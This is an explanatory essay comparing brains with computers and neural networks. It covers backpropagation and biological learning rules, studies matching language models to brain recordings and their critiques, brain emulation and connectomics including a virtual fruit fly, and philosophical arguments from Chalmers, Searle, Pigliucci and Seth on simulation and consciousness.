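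One of their experiments copied studies of brain damage. They disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game would still start. For 1,565 transistors it made no difference, and for 1,560 none of the games worked. Some of the others stopped only one game, because they do basic jobs, such as part of an addition, that happened to matter for that game. A careless researcher might have mistaken them for transistors specific to Donkey Kong. Other transistors' activity varied with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, as some neurons' activity varies with what an animal sees, but this revealed little about what those transistors did.

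The methods found real patterns but did not recover how the chip processes information. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* stresses that the researchers already knew how the chip worked, so they could tell that the analysis had failed. Jonas and Kording say only that many methods fall short when researchers use them naively. Some of these methods may also work better on brains, because brains differ from chips. For example, a brain usually survives the loss of a single cell, and neighbouring cells often do similar work.

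The study weakens some arguments both for and against the idea that brains resemble computers. If neuroscientists used these methods on a brain and found no sign of a program, they could not conclude that the brain has no program, because the same methods failed to reveal how a chip running a program worked. Finding cells that respond to faces, or an area that is necessary for speech, would not show that the brain follows an algorithm either. Differences in speed, power and precision are easier to establish, because researchers can measure them without knowing what the brain is computing.

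Better methods might not produce an explanation of the brain like the one engineers have for chips. Engineers describe a processor in levels, with transistors forming logic gates and gates forming larger units such as adders. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether the brain has a similar hierarchy.

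## Artificial neural networks compared with brains

An artificial neural network is a program, so it could resemble a brain in ways that the chip running it does not. Its units are much simpler than real neurons, but the network might learn as a brain does or, once trained, respond to a picture or a sentence with a similar pattern of activity. Neuroscientists have found better evidence of similar activity than of similar learning.

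### Backpropagation

Training shifts each weight in the direction that reduces the network's error, which requires calculating how much each weight contributed to that error. Nearly all modern networks do this by backpropagation, a method that David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized in 1986.

Suppose a network has one input, one output and one hidden unit between them, and each unit passes on its weighted input unchanged. The input is 1, the first weight is 2, the second weight is 3 and the target is 5.

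1. Run the network forwards and store the results. The hidden unit's activity is 1 × 2 = 2, and the output is 2 × 3 = 6.
2. Subtract the target from the output, which gives an error of 1.
3. Multiply the error by the hidden unit's activity. The second weight's share of the blame is 1 × 2 = 2.
4. Pass the error back through the second weight, which gives the hidden unit an error of 1 × 3 = 3. Multiply this by the input, so the first weight's share is 3 × 1 = 3.
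5. Reduce each weight by a small fraction of its share, for example a hundredth. The weights become 1.97 and 2.98.

The output is now about 5.87, which is closer to 5. In a full-sized network, each hidden unit adds up the errors from all the units it feeds, and the calculation also accounts for the function each unit applies.

The best-known objection to backpropagation as an account of the brain came from Francis Crick. In *The recent excitement about neural networks*, Crick (1989) pointed out that a neuron would have to send detailed error information rapidly backwards along its own output fibre, which he thought highly unlikely. Electrical pulses do spread back into a neuron's input branches, but they indicate to the synapses there only that the neuron has fired and carry no information about errors further along the network.

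The brain could instead use separate return connections, which are plentiful in the cortex. But step 4 multiplies the error by 3, the strength of the forward connection, so the return connection would need the same strength and would have to change whenever the forward one did. Researchers call this the weight-transport problem, and nobody has found a mechanism in the brain that keeps such pairs of connections equal.

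Backpropagation also stores the results of the forward run until the error comes back, whereas a brain keeps receiving new signals. *Invariant visual object and face learning in the ventral cortical visual pathway* notes that training usually requires a correct answer for every output unit, and finds nothing like this in the visual cortex. It also notes that many image networks copy the same weights to every part of the picture, which real synapses have no known way to do.

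### Possible substitutes in the brain

Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that the return connections need not match the forward ones. Their method, feedback alignment, sends the errors back through fixed random weights. In the example, the hidden unit's error might be 1 × 0.5 instead of 1 × 3, and the first weight would still move in the right direction, though less far. A random weight of −0.5 would move it the wrong way at first. But in a network with many units, the forward weights gradually adjust to the random feedback until most of the corrections help. The method misclassified 2.1% of handwritten digits, compared with 2.4% for backpropagation.

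Feedback alignment did far worse when Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tested it in 2018 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Other researchers came close to backpropagation's results on ImageNet by giving each return weight the same sign as the corresponding forward weight, but not necessarily the same size. The weight-transport problem is therefore less serious than it looked, though nobody has shown that a brain learns by feedback alignment.

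Predictive coding is a broader theory with more support from neuroscience. It holds that each level of the brain predicts the activity of the level below, while separate signals carry the prediction error. James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed in 2017 that a network of this kind can approximate backpropagation even though each synapse changes based only on the activity of the two neurons it connects. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* cites the brain's electrical responses to unexpected words as evidence for the theory. For example, the brain responds differently to "He spread the warm bread with socks" than to the same sentence ending in "butter". *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction as a model of the mammalian dorsal visual pathway* reports that a network trained to predict its next visual input reproduced several properties of the visual cortex. Both findings suggest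 that brains make predictions, but a brain could do that without using prediction errors to adjust its synapses as the theory proposes.

In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) propose a different principle called prospective configuration. The network first works out what its activity should be after learning, and only then changes its weights to produce that activity. In their example, a bear that sees a river expects to hear water and smell salmon, but one day an injured ear stops it from hearing the water.

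Suppose that one hidden unit links the sight of the river to the expected sound and smell, and that all weights and activities start at 1. With a step size of 0.1, backpropagation reduces the expected sound to 0.81, but it also reduces the expected smell to 0.9, although that expectation was correct. In a simple predictive coding network, the hidden unit first settles at two thirds, the value that best fits both the missing sound and the normal smell. A step of the same size then reduces the expected sound to about 0.92 and the expected smell only to about 0.99, because the weight for smell rises to compensate. For the same reduction in the expected sound, predictive coding reduces the expected smell less than a third as much as backpropagation does.

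Song and colleagues report that their method learns better than backpropagation in many situations that animals face, and reproduces some surprising results of learning experiments on people and rats. This evidence is more direct than the evidence for feedback alignment, but other learning rules might fit the same results. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* describes a model circuit that learns continuously, without separate phases, and lists measurements that could distinguish it from rival theories. Researchers have not yet made these measurements, so the brain's learning rule remains unknown.

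Whatever rule the brain uses to learn, its results differ from those of ordinary network training. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a network to add one to other numbers and then taught it to add two. The network rapidly forgot how to add one, whereas children remember the first skill when they learn the second. Developers now avoid much of this forgetting by mixing all the material during training. They usually fix the weights before anyone uses the model, whereas people keep learning from their conversations.

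### Words heard and words read

Children also learn language from far fewer words than large language models do. Estimates of how many words American children hear range from about 2 million to 7 million a year, or 26 million to 91 million by age 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), or roughly 11 trillion English words. That is more than 100,000 times as many as even a child who has heard 100 million words.

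The ratio exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the models also learned programming, medicine and many foreign languages, which few 13-year-olds know. In the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train models on at most 100 million words, the best entries in 2023 did better on the organisers' language tests than a model trained on trillions of words. Models can evidently learn much of English grammar from about as many words as a child encounters. But the winning models went through the same text many times, and they learned much less about the world than a child or a large model does.

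Children also receive information from their senses, but vision can't explain most of their advantage in learning language, because blind children learn to talk well from an ordinary number of words. LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives about 2 megabytes a second through the eyes, for a total of roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. At 4 bytes a token, Llama 3's training text comes to 6 × 10¹³ bytes. By this count the child has had more data, though most of what the eyes take in is repetitive.

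Evolution may explain more of the gap in learning efficiency between children and networks, by giving children a brain that suits the task. Nobody knows how to measure this built-in knowledge or can say exactly how much more efficient the child is as a result. A network can still match or exceed a child's skill with far more practice, so the gap in efficiency does not limit what networks can do.

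### How an encoding study works

A network and a brain might represent things in similar ways even if they learn differently. Researchers usually test this with an encoding study. People read or listen to sentences while a scanner records their brain activity. The researchers run the same sentences through a language model and record the activity of the units in one of its layers for each sentence. They then use linear regression to find the weighted sum of those activities that best predicts the response at each recorded point in the brain. In functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen, each point is a small block of tissue called a voxel.

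A good fit to the sentences used in the regression would prove nothing. One layer of GPT2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model popular in these studies, has 1,600 units, and a typical experiment has only a few hundred sentences. With more weights than sentences, the regression could match almost any recording, including random noise. The researchers therefore penalise large weights and test the regression on sentences they left out of the fitting.

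Brain recordings are also noisy, so even a perfect model could not predict them fully. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, for instance by testing how well other people's brain activity predicts one person's. If a model's predictions correlate at 0.15 with the recordings and the ceiling is 0.30, the model scores 50%. A score of 100% would mean that the model predicts a person's brain activity as well as other people's brain activity does. A model that scores 50% may still account for very little of the activity, because a correlation of 0.15 explains only about 2% of the variance.

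### The first matches

The claim that trained networks resemble brains began with research on vision. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues compared many image networks with neural recordings from monkeys. The better a network was at categorising objects, the better it predicted neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that helps to recognise objects. The top layer of their best network predicted this area well, and the middle layers predicted an earlier area, V4. The researchers had not fitted the network itself to any brain data. Later studies extended the pattern to V1, the first visual area of the cortex, which matches the early layers according to *STSBench*.

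In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues made a similar claim about language. They tested 43 models on three sets of brain recordings, and GPT2-XL scored highest, reaching 100% on one set. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to match the brain better, which the researchers took as evidence that the brain's language system works by prediction too. Even networks with random, untrained weights did surprisingly well, so the researchers suggested that their design might itself be brain-like.

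In 2022, Ariel Goldstein and colleagues recorded from electrodes in the brains of nine epilepsy patients as they listened to a podcast. Brain activity carried information about each word before the speaker said it, and the response afterwards was larger when the word was more surprising. Both results are consistent with the brain predicting words. But neighbouring words in ordinary speech are related, so activity left over from the last few words would also carry some information about the next one.

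### Prediction without a shared mechanism

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in 2023 that a network can predict brain activity well without working as the brain does. In natural photographs, shape and texture usually go together. For example, an object shaped like an elephant usually has the texture of elephant skin. A network that used only texture could therefore predict the responses of a brain that used only shape. To find out whether the network and the brain use the same feature, researchers have to change one feature and leave the other alone.

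In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested people and a standard image network on pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat covered in elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's matched the shape about 96% of the time, compared with 22% for the network. Studies using ordinary photographs could easily miss this difference.

Some of Bowers's critics replied that no rival theory predicts the brain's responses to arbitrary pictures nearly as well, and that researchers can correct a network once they have found a fault. The texture problem partly supports them, because a much larger network that Google described in 2023 chose shape over texture 87% of the time. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* addresses Bowers's challenge more directly by varying one property of the images. The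 networks' accuracy and confidence diverged in the same way as people's. However, according to the paper, the images might explain this rather than a shared mechanism.

Other results support Bowers's main point. According to *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well*, networks with different designs predict activity in the visual cortex equally well after training and fitting, though they can't all have the brain's design. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks directly on brain scans. A network with a separate branch for each visual area predicted the scans accurately without developing the sequence of stages that had seemed brain-like in earlier networks.

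### Shuffled sentences and simple features

In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) found a more basic problem with the language results, in how Schrimpf's group had divided the data. In one experiment, people read passages of three or four sentences. Schrimpf's group chose the test sentences at random, so the regression might train on the second and fourth sentences of a passage and be tested on the third. Brain activity recorded close together in time tends to be similar, whatever the person is reading. A model could therefore score well just by having similar activity for neighbouring sentences.

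To find out how much this mattered, the researchers built a baseline that contained no information about words. It gave each passage its own pattern of numbers, with similar numbers for nearby sentences, and it beat GPT2-XL when the sentences were shuffled. When they held back whole passages instead, the baseline became useless and GPT2-XL's score fell. The ranking of GPT2-XL's layers also nearly reversed, with the middle layers now matching the brain best instead of the early and late ones.

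GPT2-XL still explained about 3.4% of the variance under the stricter test. But three simple features together explained 3.2%. These were the length of the sentence, its position in the passage and a fixed set of numbers representing each word's meaning. The numbers for "bank" are the same in "river bank" and "bank loan", whereas a language model takes the context into account. Adding GPT2-XL and two more features of the sentences to these three raised the total only to 3.8%.

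In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (2026; preprint 2025), Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues repeated the analysis with more models and all three of Schrimpf's datasets. The table shows how much of GPT2-XL's match with the brain the simpler explanations could account for.

| Experiment | Nearness in time, with shuffled data | Simple features, without shuffling |
|---|---|---|
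| 10 people read short passages | Over 80% | Over 85% |
| 5 people read single sentences | Over 50% | Over 80% |
| 5 people listened to stories | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Without shuffling, models that predicted words better no longer matched the brain better, unless the comparison included fixed word lists, which do badly at both. Position and the number of words accounted for essentially all of the match with untrained networks. These findings remove most of the support that Schrimpf's study gave to the idea that brains and language models share a method.

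They matter less for the field as a whole. Of 28 studies that Hadidi and colleagues reviewed on other datasets, only one had shuffled its data. Larger studies with longer, more natural stories often find that models that predict words better also match the brain better, although the evidence is mixed. Position can also be a meaningful feature. As someone reads a sentence, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word, and this may reflect the meaning the reader is building up.

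### Replies and newer results

*From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025), which Schrimpf co-wrote, comes closest to a reply. The researchers held back whole topics, which halved the trained models' raw scores. The scores also fell when the models received random strings of tokens instead of the sentences people had read. Untrained networks still scored about half as much as trained ones, which the researchers attribute to the way such networks combine words across a sentence. Their tests found that information about word position contributed to the untrained networks' scores, so they and Hadidi's group disagree partly about whether position is an interesting feature of language or a nuisance.

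The researchers also followed eight models through training on 300 billion tokens. The match with the brain's language areas rose sharply, peaked at about 8 billion tokens and then levelled off, around the time the models had learned most of their grammar. Their knowledge and reasoning kept improving. Larger models matched the brain no better than smaller ones when the researchers used the same number of units from each. As the models surpassed people at predicting the next word, the words they predicted poorly became a worse guide to where human readers slow down.

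*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found the match between language models and brain activity in people who listened to stories in Mandarin, English or French. But how surprising the words were did not explain which of the models' layers matched best, which counts against the idea that the match comes from prediction. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* suggests instead that a model has to learn many features of language to predict words, and that the brain happens to use many of the same features.

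*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes an experiment that trained language models to match brain activity poorly while still predicting words well. These models did worse on tests of grammar and meaning, and the researchers conclude that matching the brain is necessary for competence in language. A weaker conclusion seems safer. If brains and models both need to represent grammar and meaning, training that removes whatever predicts brain activity will also remove some of that information from the model, even if brains and models use it in quite different ways.

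Stricter tests require more than accurate prediction. For example, if the activity of one visual area closely resembles that of a second area and barely resembles that of a third, a network layer that truly matches the first area should show the same pattern of resemblance to the other two. *Only Brains Align with Brains* reports that these patterns are very stable from one person to another, but that even top-ranked image networks often fail to reproduce them. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, applied several strict tests to language models and found that none passed. There is reason for some caution about this result, because in one of the three main datasets, brain recordings from different people also failed when compared with one another.

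### Similar representations in different systems

Despite the criticism, artificial networks resemble brains in some ways. Trained image networks and visual cortex both represent whole objects as well as simple local features such as edges, and language models represent differences in meaning that also appear in brain recordings. A model of text can even resemble brain activity during vision. *High-level visual representations in the human brain are aligned with large language models* compared people's brain activity as they looked at photographs with a language model's activity for written captions of the same scenes. The model's activity for whole captions matched activity in later visual areas better than an average of its activity for the separate words did, so the relations between the words also mattered.

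These similarities are in the information that the two systems represent, at a fairly coarse level. They may arise because brains and networks deal with the same world. Two maps of a city show the streets in the same places, even if one was made from satellite photographs and the other by surveyors on foot. Similarly, any system that describes scenes accurately has to distinguish a person walking a dog from an empty field, however it learned to do so.

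A child and a language model learn very differently. A child learns partly by grasping things, moving around and seeing what happens, while a language model learns from text that people have already written. A child's brain also grows new connections and loses others as it learns, whereas a language model usually starts with its full set of connections. Neuroscientists can still use networks as experimental stand-ins for brains, because they can alter a network freely. The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* describes efforts to make language models more useful for this by training them further on brain recordings. The need for this extra training suggests that ordinary training leaves the models only partly brain-like.

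A language model can also become more capable without becoming more like a brain, so similarity to the brain is a poor guide to a network's abilities. In AlKhamissi's study, the models' match with the brain stopped improving after less than 3% of the training, while their reasoning was still getting better.

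## Simulating a brain, and what a simulation would show

Engineers might reach human-level AI by copying a brain instead of training a network that works differently. Chalmers uses this possibility to support his equivalence premise, which says that people will build AI before long unless something stops them. This part of his case depends most on a computer being able to do what a brain does.

### The emulation argument

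An emulation, as Chalmers uses the word, simulates a brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. His argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system of parts that interact according to laws, so a kidney is a machine too. The premise that the brain is a machine doesn't require it to be a computer. Pigliucci, who thinks intelligence comes from a physical brain, could accept it. The premise conflicts mainly with the view that a nonphysical mind changes what the brain does. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for this strong form. He doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

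The third premise is true almost by definition, because an emulation reproduces roughly human behaviour and Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise. Chalmers supports it by claiming that a program can simulate the smallest physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and can therefore simulate any machine made of them. The Church-Turing thesis doesn't establish this claim, which is about physics. Even if the claim is true, nobody could emulate a brain that way. A brain contains about 10²⁶ atoms, and programs that simulate molecules usually advance by about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds at a time. At one operation per atom per step, simulating a brain in real time would take about 10⁴¹ operations per second, which would require about 2 × 10²⁵ B200 chips.

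A practical emulation has to leave out nearly all of this detail, and somebody has to know which details are safe to omit. An essay in The New Atlantis makes this objection to brain emulation. Programmers who emulate an old computer don't have this problem. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* gives the example of the Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer. An emulator that reproduces its instructions and their timing will run its software and can ignore the voltages in its circuits. Nobody has a list of the brain's instructions, or knows whether it has any.

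In response to a similar objection, Chalmers argues that brute-force emulation could work without much theory, and that researchers could then learn the theory by experimenting on the emulation. That helps only if they can include more detail than they need. The less detail they can include, the more they have to know in advance about which details matter.

Chalmers argues that an emulation only has to match the brain to within something like its ordinary background noise. He was replying to the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky, who suggested that copying a person exactly might mean repeating the history of the universe. A simulated atmosphere soon departs from the real weather but keeps producing believable weather. In the same way, an emulated person might order tea on a day when the original would have ordered coffee.

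Chalmers also sets a generous timeline. He expects good simulations of individual cells, their connections and their plasticity by 2100. He allows a second century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall layout, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admits that these are rough, intuitive estimates.

### How far emulation has come

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) surveys twenty years of progress and sets a stricter standard than Chalmers does. In its terms, a simulation only has to match a system's outputs, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal dynamics, at some chosen level of detail. A minimal brain emulation would include nearly every neuron, follow an accurate map of the synapses, distinguish cell types and run on the timescale of individual spikes.

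Researchers call such a map a connectome. They make one by cutting a brain into extremely thin slices, photographing the slices with an electron microscope and tracing each neuron from one image to the next. By 2025 they had mapped the following:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped down to the synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | About 300 | The whole nervous system |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Scanned, but not fully reconstructed |
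| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | A whole female brain and a whole male central nervous system |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 mm³ of visual cortex, from a brain of 420 to 460 mm³ |
| Human | About 86 billion | About 1 mm³ of cortex, from a brain of over a million mm³ |

The worm C. elegans is the longest-running test of how much a connectome helps in simulating a nervous system. Biologists published its wiring in 1986. Simulated worms in simulated bodies can now reproduce some basic behaviours, but no one has yet faithfully emulated the animal. One reason is that researchers have recorded only about half of its neurons at single-cell resolution, so they can't check most of a model's internal activity against the real worm's.

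The mouse map, which a large American consortium published in 2025, contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers recorded the activity of tens of thousands of those neurons while the mouse watched videos. Data on both wiring and activity from the same animal are rare and valuable for modelling, but the map covers less than a quarter of one percent of the brain.

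Money is an obstacle to going further. According to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, the original worm connectome cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, and recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. At that rate, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Most of the money goes to correcting the software's tracing errors by hand. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, and proofreading it another $7 billion to $21 billion. Better software could therefore cut the price greatly.

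Computing power is less of an obstacle than these costs. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale simulation needs about 10¹⁹ operations a second, but is limited more by memory and the links between chips. Researchers have run simplified networks approaching the size of a human brain. But they have mapped less than a millionth of a human brain, so the wiring in those networks is nothing like a real person's.

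The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says that human brain emulation will happen, likely in a few decades. One of the institute's scientists helped write the 2025 survey, so this isn't an independent assessment. Chalmers was a little sceptical of forecasts in decades, but his argument requires only a timescale of centuries.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly's connectome into a working model of about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, which shows how much wiring alone can explain. They used a very simple model neuron, called leaky integrate-and-fire, that adds up incoming signals, steadily loses voltage and fires when the voltage reaches a threshold. Suppose each incoming spike adds 4 units of voltage, half the voltage leaks away between steps and the threshold is 10. With one spike per step, the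 voltage reaches 4, 6, 7 and then 7.5, and it never passes 8, so the neuron stays silent. If three spikes arrive in the same step, the voltage jumps from 0 to 12 and the neuron fires.

When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the network to the motor neurons that a fly uses to feed. The model also predicted parts of the circuit for grooming. These results are impressive for a model with such crude neurons, and they suggest that the pattern of connections carries much information about behaviour.

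Even so, a wiring diagram doesn't determine what a circuit does. Take two neurons, A and B, each with a synapse on the other. If both synapses excite, the neurons can keep each other active. If both inhibit, the more active neuron can silence the other. If A excites B and B inhibits A, a steady input to A can make their activity alternate. The diagram looks the same in all three cases. For the fly, software predicts from the microscope images which chemical each neuron releases, and the modellers use that prediction to decide whether the neuron's synapses excite or inhibit.

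A connectome also lacks most information about the proteins that determine how strongly a cell responds, and about the hormones and other chemicals that change the behaviour of whole groups of neurons. Nobody knows how much of this a faithful emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues leave open the importance of gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells, and of glia, the brain's other main type of cell.

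Recording the brain's activity would fill some of these gaps, but no experiment has captured at least 95% of the neurons in any animal's brain with single-neuron resolution. The usual method images calcium levels between 1 and 30 times a second, so it may not distinguish two spikes ten milliseconds apart from a single spike. Recording alone also can't establish which neurons drive others. If neuron A always fires just before neuron B, A may be driving B, or a third cell may be driving both. Researchers have to silence A and see whether B still fires.

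### A fly on a computer

In March 2026 the American company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean itself and then ate. The company's chief executive called the fly "a real uploaded animal", as Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) reports.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. The company connected Shiu's brain model and another group's model of the fly's visual system to an existing simulated body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensory signals from the body to the brain model and commands back to the body. For instance, virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae, and signals from these neurons lead to grooming.

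A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon used only a handful, including two for steering and one for walking forwards. It set by hand how strongly each affects the body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, work out the leg movements. The company compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. It acknowledges that the visual model barely affected the fly's behaviour, and that learning and internal states such as hunger were largely missing.

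The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, argues that the demonstration hides the brain model's faults. If the simulated body can already walk, even a badly timed signal from the brain model can produce a convincing step. A University of Washington team made a related point in *The digital sphinx*. They connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The simulated fly walked, even though worms have no legs.

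The comparison isn't exact. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning to join its parts, but Eon's own account describes hand-chosen connections and controllers already trained to walk. Reviewers of the sphinx paper welcomed its warning but found gaps in it. One asked the team to test a random network in place of the worm's. Another pointed out that the worm's circuits can produce rhythms, which walking needs, so the result may be more meaningful than it looks.

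Still, a walking fly is poor evidence of an emulated brain if a worm's wiring can also make the fly walk. Shiu, who works for Eon, holds shares in it and co-wrote the 2025 survey, told The Transmitter that the system is "not a full blown copy of a fly". Better evidence would come from inside the model. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* mentions a patch of activity that works like a compass, moving around a ring of neurons as a fly turns. An emulation should have the same patch, moving in the same way.

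Chalmers judges an emulation by its behaviour, but he requires it to behave like the original in general, not just in one video, so the sphinx probably doesn't count against his view. A fly reacts differently to sugar when it is hungry than when it is fed, and differently to other flies when it is courting. A worm's wiring with a trained interface would be unlikely to pass hundreds of such tests without being trained for them.

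### Other routes to human-level AI

An emulation of an average person would be about as intelligent as an average person. A more accurate copy would only be more like that person, so Chalmers concedes that emulation "will not on its own suffice for AI+". Engineers could run emulations faster or in large groups, but he doesn't count speed as intelligence. They could also alter the emulated brains, or use them to learn how thinking works. He thinks emulation would then help people find another method that does lead past the human level.

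Chalmers also argues from evolution. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out that even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, anyone who wonders about the question would live on a planet where it did. Its appearance on Earth is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that intelligence evolves easily. Signs of intelligence in octopuses, which evolved it separately from mammals, are better evidence. Chalmers accepts that the objection raises doubts, and he relies mainly on the emulation argument.

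Machine learning was also on his 2010 list of possible routes, and it has since advanced much further than emulation. Trained networks write working software, while the most complete simulated brain is an insect's and lacks hunger and learning. Someone defending the equivalence premise today would do better to start with trained networks. Their design depends little on the details of real brains, so even a proof that nobody could ever emulate a brain would not rule out this route.

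### Understanding and bodies

Several critics of Chalmers thought that AI would lack something more basic than computing power. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield thought it would lack understanding, which she distinguished from processing information. She also doubted that anyone could upload a brain to a computer, because neurons keep adapting to new situations rather than acting as fixed components.

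Chalmers replies that a program can also simulate the adaptation and the chemistry behind it. This would take more detail, but he sees no obstacle in principle. He also says the argument still works if "understanding" replaces "intelligence" throughout. An emulation would understand as much as a person does, and systems with greater understanding could build systems that understand even more.

The substitution works if understanding is an ability. We say that a mechanic understands engines if she can work out why one has stopped and fix it, and an emulation of her brain should be able to do the same. But some people use "understanding" for a conscious experience of grasping what words mean. The new argument is much less secure if the word is used that way, because reproducing the mechanic's behaviour might not reproduce the experience.

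The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen objected that intelligence needs a body and an environment, so an isolated brain in a computer would not be enough. Chalmers accepts that these may matter but answers that engineers can supply them, either with a robot or by simulating the body and its surroundings along with the brain. Heylighen also argued that a machine without values would soon stop improving, and that values depend on a rich environment. Chalmers gives the same answer, since engineers can supply the environment.

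It is a good answer to the claim that AI is impossible, but bodies and environments have drawbacks. Eon's fly shows how hard it is to connect a brain model to even a simple body. A robot also has to learn in real time. A simulated world can run faster, but it contains only what its programmers put into it, so a machine couldn't use it to discover how an untested drug affects real patients.

Embodiment is less of a problem for emulating an adult's brain than for building a machine that starts from nothing. The brain already contains the results of decades of walking, handling things and talking to people. An accurate copy would preserve these results, though it would still need some kind of body to continue acting and learning.

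### Simulated storms and simulated sums

John Searle made the best-known argument that a simulation of a mind need not have a mind. In 1980 he imagined himself in a room, following English instructions for arranging Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand Chinese. He concluded that a computer doesn't understand language merely because it runs the right program.

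Searle reached the same conclusion about brain simulation. He imagined the man in the room operating a huge system of water pipes, with one connection for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The man opens the right valves and the system produces the right answers, but Searle held that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He also remarked that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to get us wet.

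Pigliucci (2014) argued that if consciousness is a biological process like photosynthesis, simulating a brain will not produce it. A program can simulate every reaction in photosynthesis without producing any sugar. His chapter appeared in the same book as Chalmers's *Mind Uploading* (2014), an extract from the singularity paper.

A simulation can have some of the properties of the thing it simulates. A calculator app imitates a pocket calculator, but it really does multiply 12 by 12 and get 144. Chalmers says that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet but "a simulated computer is a computer". He thinks a simulation keeps the properties that depend only on how a system's parts affect one another, and that being a computer is such a property, unlike being wet.

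Intelligence in the behavioural sense is more like calculation than photosynthesis. A clever brain produces answers, plans and designs, which are just as real when they come from a simulation. If an emulated engineer works out how to build a better chip, a factory can make it. A simulated leaf's output could not be turned into food in the same way.

Some of the brain's products are physical substances, as sugar is. For example, the brain releases the hormone oxytocin into the blood. A simulation would need a supply of the real chemical to have the same effect on a body, but designing a chip doesn't require releasing oxytocin.

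It is harder to say which comparison suits consciousness. Pigliucci treats consciousness as something a particular kind of matter produces, while Chalmers treats it as something that depends on organisation. Neither comparison proves its conclusion, because each rests on a premise the other side disputes. Also, no instrument detects consciousness the way a chemical test detects sugar.

### Seth's case for living bodies

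In a 2025 paper, the British neuroscientist Anil Seth argued that consciousness probably depends on being alive. He thinks people expect intelligent machines to be conscious because intelligence and consciousness go together in humans, but that is no reason to expect the same in software. He also rejects the idea that the mind is a program that happens to run on a brain. Like Brette, he sees no clear division between software and hardware in a brain.

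Seth's positive case starts from the view that emotions and the basic feeling of being alive come from the brain constantly predicting and regulating things like temperature, heartbeat and blood sugar. This regulation matters because a living thing, down to its individual cells, has to keep rebuilding itself or die. A computer that simulates metabolism doesn't have to do any of this to keep existing. Seth concludes that consciousness is unlikely in current kinds of AI, but that it becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or more like living things.

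Seth presents this view as plausible but unproven. Every creature that scientists confidently regard as conscious is alive, but each also has an elaborately organised nervous system. Without an undisputed case of a conscious being that has only one of these features, we can't tell from the correlation which one matters. His argument is stronger when he asks people who think computation is enough for consciousness to argue for that claim instead of assuming it.

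### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers does offer such an argument. He imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with electronic parts, each of which affects its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did. The person still behaves as before and says that nothing has changed. By the end, the whole brain is electronic, and the person's consciousness must have vanished suddenly, faded gradually or stayed.

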